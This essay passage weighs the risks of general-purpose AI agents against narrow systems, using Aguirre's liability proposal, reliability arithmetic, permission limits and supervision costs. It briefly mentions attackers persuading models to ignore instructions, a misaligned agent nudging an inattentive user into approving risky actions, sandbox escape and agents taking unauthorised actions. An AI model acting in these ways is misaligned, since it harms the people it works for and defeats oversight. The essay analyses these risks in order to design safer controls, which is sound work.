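The physicist Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building AI that outperforms people at everything. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) adds intelligence to autonomy and generality, and argues that the most acute risks arise where all three are high. He also explains why some kinds of unpredictability are tolerable. A top chess program may make moves no human could predict, but it will only play chess. People can't reliably predict which subjects a general system will deal with or what sort of thing it will do, let alone its exact answers.

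This distinction fits the Perseverance rover well. Its driving software can choose a path the planners didn't expect, but that doesn't worry them because the path will still run between two waypoints.

Aguirre would make developers of systems with all three properties strictly liable, which means they would pay for harm even if they had been careful. Developers could avoid this by showing that a system was weak, narrow or passive, or that they could guarantee control of it. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, so it would remain under existing regulation, and presumably so would a lander. A general assistant with limited abilities would also be exempt from strict liability, even though it could still pay the wrong person. His scheme is therefore a better guide to catastrophic risks than to everyday ones.

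### What could generality add?

The best argument for general-purpose agents comes from narrow systems that failed. The Hakuto-R lander's software rejected correct altimeter readings, the 737 MAX's software relied on a faulty sensor, and the robot ANYmal 1 stayed behind a barrier because it couldn't cancel a command. In each case, someone with ordinary knowledge of the world and a clear view of the data might have realised that the machine had misinterpreted its situation.

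Narrow changes can prevent all three failures, but engineers usually discover which change they need only after the loss. To get it right the first time, they have to foresee every important surprise, which takes a lot of work and is sometimes impossible. Aguirre points out that even driving, which seems like a narrow task, takes extensive knowledge of the real world to do reliably. A system that already had such knowledge might leave its designers fewer surprises to foresee.

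Whether this makes a machine safer depends on how often surprises happen and how often the general system fails when nothing surprising happens. Let u be the probability that a mission meets a surprise. Let a be the chance that a surprise defeats the narrow system, b the chance that it defeats the general one, and g the general system's extra chance of failing on an ordinary mission. The general system is safer overall if

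u(a − b) > (1 − u)g

Suppose one mission in ten involves a surprise, and that 90 per cent of narrow systems and 50 per cent of general ones fail when this happens. The general system is then safer if g is below about 4.4 per cent. With an accurate simulator, engineers could show this at 95 per cent confidence by running 66 simulated missions in a row without a failure.

If surprises affect only one flight in a million and the other numbers stay the same, the general system must fail on no more than about 0.4 extra flights in a million. Showing this would take roughly 7.5 million faultless trials. General-purpose agents are therefore most promising for first visits to unfamiliar places and least promising as replacements for machines that nearly always work.

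The weak point in this calculation is b, because nobody can directly measure how well a system handles surprises that nobody has thought of. Testers can hide surprises from the developers, as DARPA did when it rearranged its underground course overnight, but they still have to think of them. Broad knowledge also doesn't guarantee that a model will detect when a problem is beyond its ability. In de Curtò and colleagues' ten spacecraft scenarios, language models were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

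### What does generality cost?

General-purpose agents are harder to check than narrow ones, partly because they take many steps. Aguirre considers a 20-step task in which any mistake ruins the result. If each step is 97 per cent reliable, the task succeeds about 54 per cent of the time. For the task to succeed 99 per cent of the time, each step must be about 99.95 per cent reliable. An agent that notices and corrects its own mistakes will do better, but then developers have to check how reliably it notices them.

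The number of possible actions makes the problem worse. A protection relay can open a circuit breaker or leave it closed, and engineers can study both outcomes. An agent that picks one of 50 tools at each of ten steps can follow nearly 100 quadrillion sequences (50^10), not counting the different inputs it could give each tool. If it writes its own programs, the number of possible sequences has no fixed limit.

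Mitchell and colleagues warn that individually safe steps can combine in harmful ways. An office agent may need permission to read salary records and to send email. Each permission is harmless by itself, but an agent with both could email everyone's salary details to a customer.

The people harmed by a mistake are also different. When Ran disappeared under the ice, its owner and insurer bore the loss, and they had agreed to take that risk. An office agent's mistakes can affect customers, suppliers and people who have never heard of it. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of an agent that has access to someone's bank account and could empty it.

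Some narrow machines also endanger bystanders, as the 737 MAX crashes and the Iberian blackout showed. But in those cases regulators knew who was at risk and could demand evidence about a particular function. With a general-purpose agent, the possible victims depend on what its user asks it to do.

### A general model with narrow authority

Designers may be able to get some of the benefits of generality by letting a general model interpret a situation while giving it control over very few actions. In Mousist's ASTREA, on the International Space Station, the language model could change only one setting of a separate temperature controller. Similarly, engineers checked Claude's Mars route before the rover's own software followed it.

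This compromise is attractive because the response to a surprise can often be simple, even if recognising the surprise takes broad knowledge. But a model with narrow authority can still do a lot of damage. The whole mission of ispace's Hakuto-R lander depended on whether its software trusted the altimeter, so a model allowed to make only that decision could have caused the mission to fail. Before relying on a limit, designers should consider what would happen if the model took the worst permitted action at the worst possible moment. The result would be tolerable if the model could only isolate laptops, but not if it could make a lander ignore its altimeter.

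The limits also have to hold. Instructions in words are the weakest kind, because a model may misinterpret them or an attacker may persuade it to ignore them. Giving an agent an account that can't open salary records is much safer than asking it not to open them. Even then, people have to choose the limit carefully. An agent limited to $500 per payment can still pay out $9,980 in 20 payments of $499, so its owner should also limit the daily total.

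Aguirre wants any autonomy to come with a guarantee, which he defines as a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it. One possibility is to prove mathematically that a person can always shut the system down. Such a proof is more realistic for a short program surrounding the model than for the model itself. Proofs also work better for a rule like "no more than $500 a day" than for "do nothing harmful", which nobody knows how to write as a specification.

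People can weaken a limit as well. A model that only produces text can affect the world through whoever reads it, which is why Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave ChatGPT-3.5 a score above zero for efficacy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* raises the possibility that an agent whose aims conflict with its user's could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky actions, and human approval adds no safety if the user approves everything.

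Owners also tend to add tools to an agent that works well. An agent with 10 permissions has 45 pairs that might interact badly, and one with 20 has 190. Someone who approves each addition separately may never consider the pairs. Aguirre expects something similar in the models themselves, because greatly increasing one of his three properties tends to increase the others. He thinks it may be hard to build a very capable general system that cannot easily be made autonomous.

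*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes certificates to control this drift. An independent body would test an agent and certify the highest level of autonomy at which it may operate with particular tools in a particular setting. If the developer changed the tools or the setting, the certificate would need renewing. This is sensible, like retesting an aircraft system after a modification. However, developers may change an agent's tools every week. The proposal allows quicker renewal after minor changes, but somebody would have to decide which changes are minor, and a single new permission can matter a great deal.

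In 2026 AI companies disclosed that agents like these had taken actions nobody had authorised, so owners shouldn't assume that a limit will hold just because they have written it down. Margaret Mitchell said in *The Coming Age of Agentic AI*, a podcast episode from the Institute for Security and Technology, that developers were deploying agents without matching advances in security and privacy.

Developers could also limit the model's abilities instead of its permissions. Aguirre suggests that they could use about half of their computing power to train a general model and the other half to make it very good at a narrow range of tasks. The model would then be specialised in one field but have enough general knowledge to recognise many surprises. It might suit a Europa lander, though engineers would still have to show that it behaved well in unfamiliar conditions.

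### The cases compared

The last column of this table is a judgement about whether the task needs a general-purpose agent, not whether one might be useful.

| Case | Why live supervision fails | Action set | Fallback state | Who bears the harm | Is generality needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars landing | Impossible | Parachute, engines, choice of landing spot | None during the descent | The space agency | No |
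| Robot under an ice shelf | Impossible beyond a tether's reach | Steering and measuring | Only in open water | The owner and insurer | No |
| Drone with a lost link | Impossible until the link returns | A route planned in advance | Landing | The owner and people nearby | No |
| Relay on a power grid | Too slow | Opening a circuit breaker | Disconnection, though many at once can bring down the grid | The owner, sometimes everyone on the grid | No |
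| Filter against flood attacks | Too slow | Dropping matching traffic | The rule expires | Visitors it blocks by mistake | No |
| Cyber agent on a military vehicle | Impossible under jamming | Almost anything on one computer, within set rules | Often none in battle | The crew and people nearby | Perhaps, for that one job |
| Probe that stays at another star | Impossible | Very large if it builds things | A stable orbit | Mostly its builders | Perhaps |
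| Office agent | Usually only costly | Whatever its accounts and tools allow | Saving a draft and waiting | The owner, customers and strangers | No, for most individual tasks |
| Coding agent | Usually only costly | Almost any program it can write and run | Leaving the code unreleased | The owner and everyone who uses the code | Often, to write varied programs |

Office and coding agents have some of the largest action sets in the table and can harm the most varied group of people. They are also among the easiest to supervise and can nearly always stop safely. Coding agents often do need generality, because programmers ask for such different things, but they don't need to release their work unsupervised. The tasks that call for generality are therefore different from the tasks that call for acting alone.

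### Do the reasons transfer to office and coding agents?

Most office work can wait for a person. If an agent is unsure about a contract, it can save a draft and ask, and its owners can hold its messages and payments. Trading and network defence are exceptions, but only for particular fast actions.

Programmers can separate writing code from releasing it. They can let a coding agent write and test programs all night in a sandbox, a closed environment whose contents can't affect anything outside, and have someone review the result before customers receive it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* accepts that in such an environment developers might justify even its highest level of autonomy, where the only human control is an emergency switch.

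This arrangement is probably the closest thing in software to leaving a rover parked safely until Earth replies. But it depends on the sandbox holding, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that safety researchers worry about very capable agents escaping. The owners of a capable agent should therefore monitor the sandbox's boundary live, even if nobody watches each program the agent writes.

A more awkward problem is that an agent can work faster than people can check it. If an agent writes 3,000 lines of code in a day and a programmer can review 300 lines an hour, one day's output takes ten hours to review. Because the code can be held until someone reviews it, the company could hire another reviewer, ask for smaller changes or have the agent write less.

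Frequent approvals are a poor solution. Someone who handles 200 requests in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, even without breaks. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, that person will see about one a week and may well approve it out of habit. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists such rubber-stamping as an unsolved problem, along with getting an agent to recognise which of its actions are consequential. Owners usually do better to choose a few kinds of action that always need approval and give reviewers enough time to examine each request.

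*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* also suggests that people might sometimes make the result worse, for example when the information is too complex for them to follow. CSIRO Data61 found that operators did so when they overruled its robots on rough ground. This is a legitimate reason to keep people out of certain decisions, but somebody has to demonstrate that people make the result worse for each kind of decision.

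### Isn't cost a good enough reason?

The owner of an office agent might object that cost is a good reason to do without supervision. Nobody pays a guard to watch a thermostat, and a space agency may reasonably decide that a relay satellite at Jupiter would cost too much. The owner could argue that if cost can justify leaving a lander alone for 45 hours, it can also justify leaving an office agent alone overnight.

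The cost of supervision can justify leaving a general-purpose agent unsupervised, but the owner then has to show that supervision costs more than the harm it would prevent. In a hypothetical case, an agent does 10,000 tasks a month and makes a mistake in one of every 1,000. A reviewer earns $30 an hour, spends two minutes on each task and catches 80 per cent of mistakes. Most mistakes cost $100, but in 500 of the tasks, such as large payments, a mistake costs $8,000.

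| Tasks reviewed each month | Cost of review | Expected harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 9,500 routine tasks | $9,500 | $760 |
| 500 large payments | $500 | $3,200 |

In this example, cost justifies the owner in leaving the agent unsupervised on routine tasks, which make up 95 per cent of the work, but not on large payments, where a mistake does the most damage.

The answer also depends on who pays for mistakes. Suppose the owner bears only $1,000 of each $8,000 loss and customers bear the rest. Reviewing the large payments would then save the owner $400 a month but cost $500, so a company that considered only its own money would stop. Strict liability would make the owner bear the other $7,000 too. Aguirre would reserve it for the most dangerous systems, but the same reasoning applies to an ordinary agent whose mistakes harm other people.

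Office agents have one advantage over landers because they repeat similar tasks thousands of times. An owner can supervise an agent closely at first and measure how often it goes wrong. If the error rate fell to one in 10,000, reviewing the large payments would cost $500 and prevent only $320 of harm, so the owner could reasonably stop reviewing them. An update to the model would weaken that evidence, and the owner should then resume the reviews.

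Rare disasters make this calculation unreliable. If one task in a million led the agent to do $50 million of damage, that would add $50 to the expected cost of every task, many times the cost of a review. An owner who had checked 3,000 tasks without finding a mistake would have seen no sign of this risk. The only cheap protection is to remove the permissions that make such a disaster possible, which also makes the agent less general.
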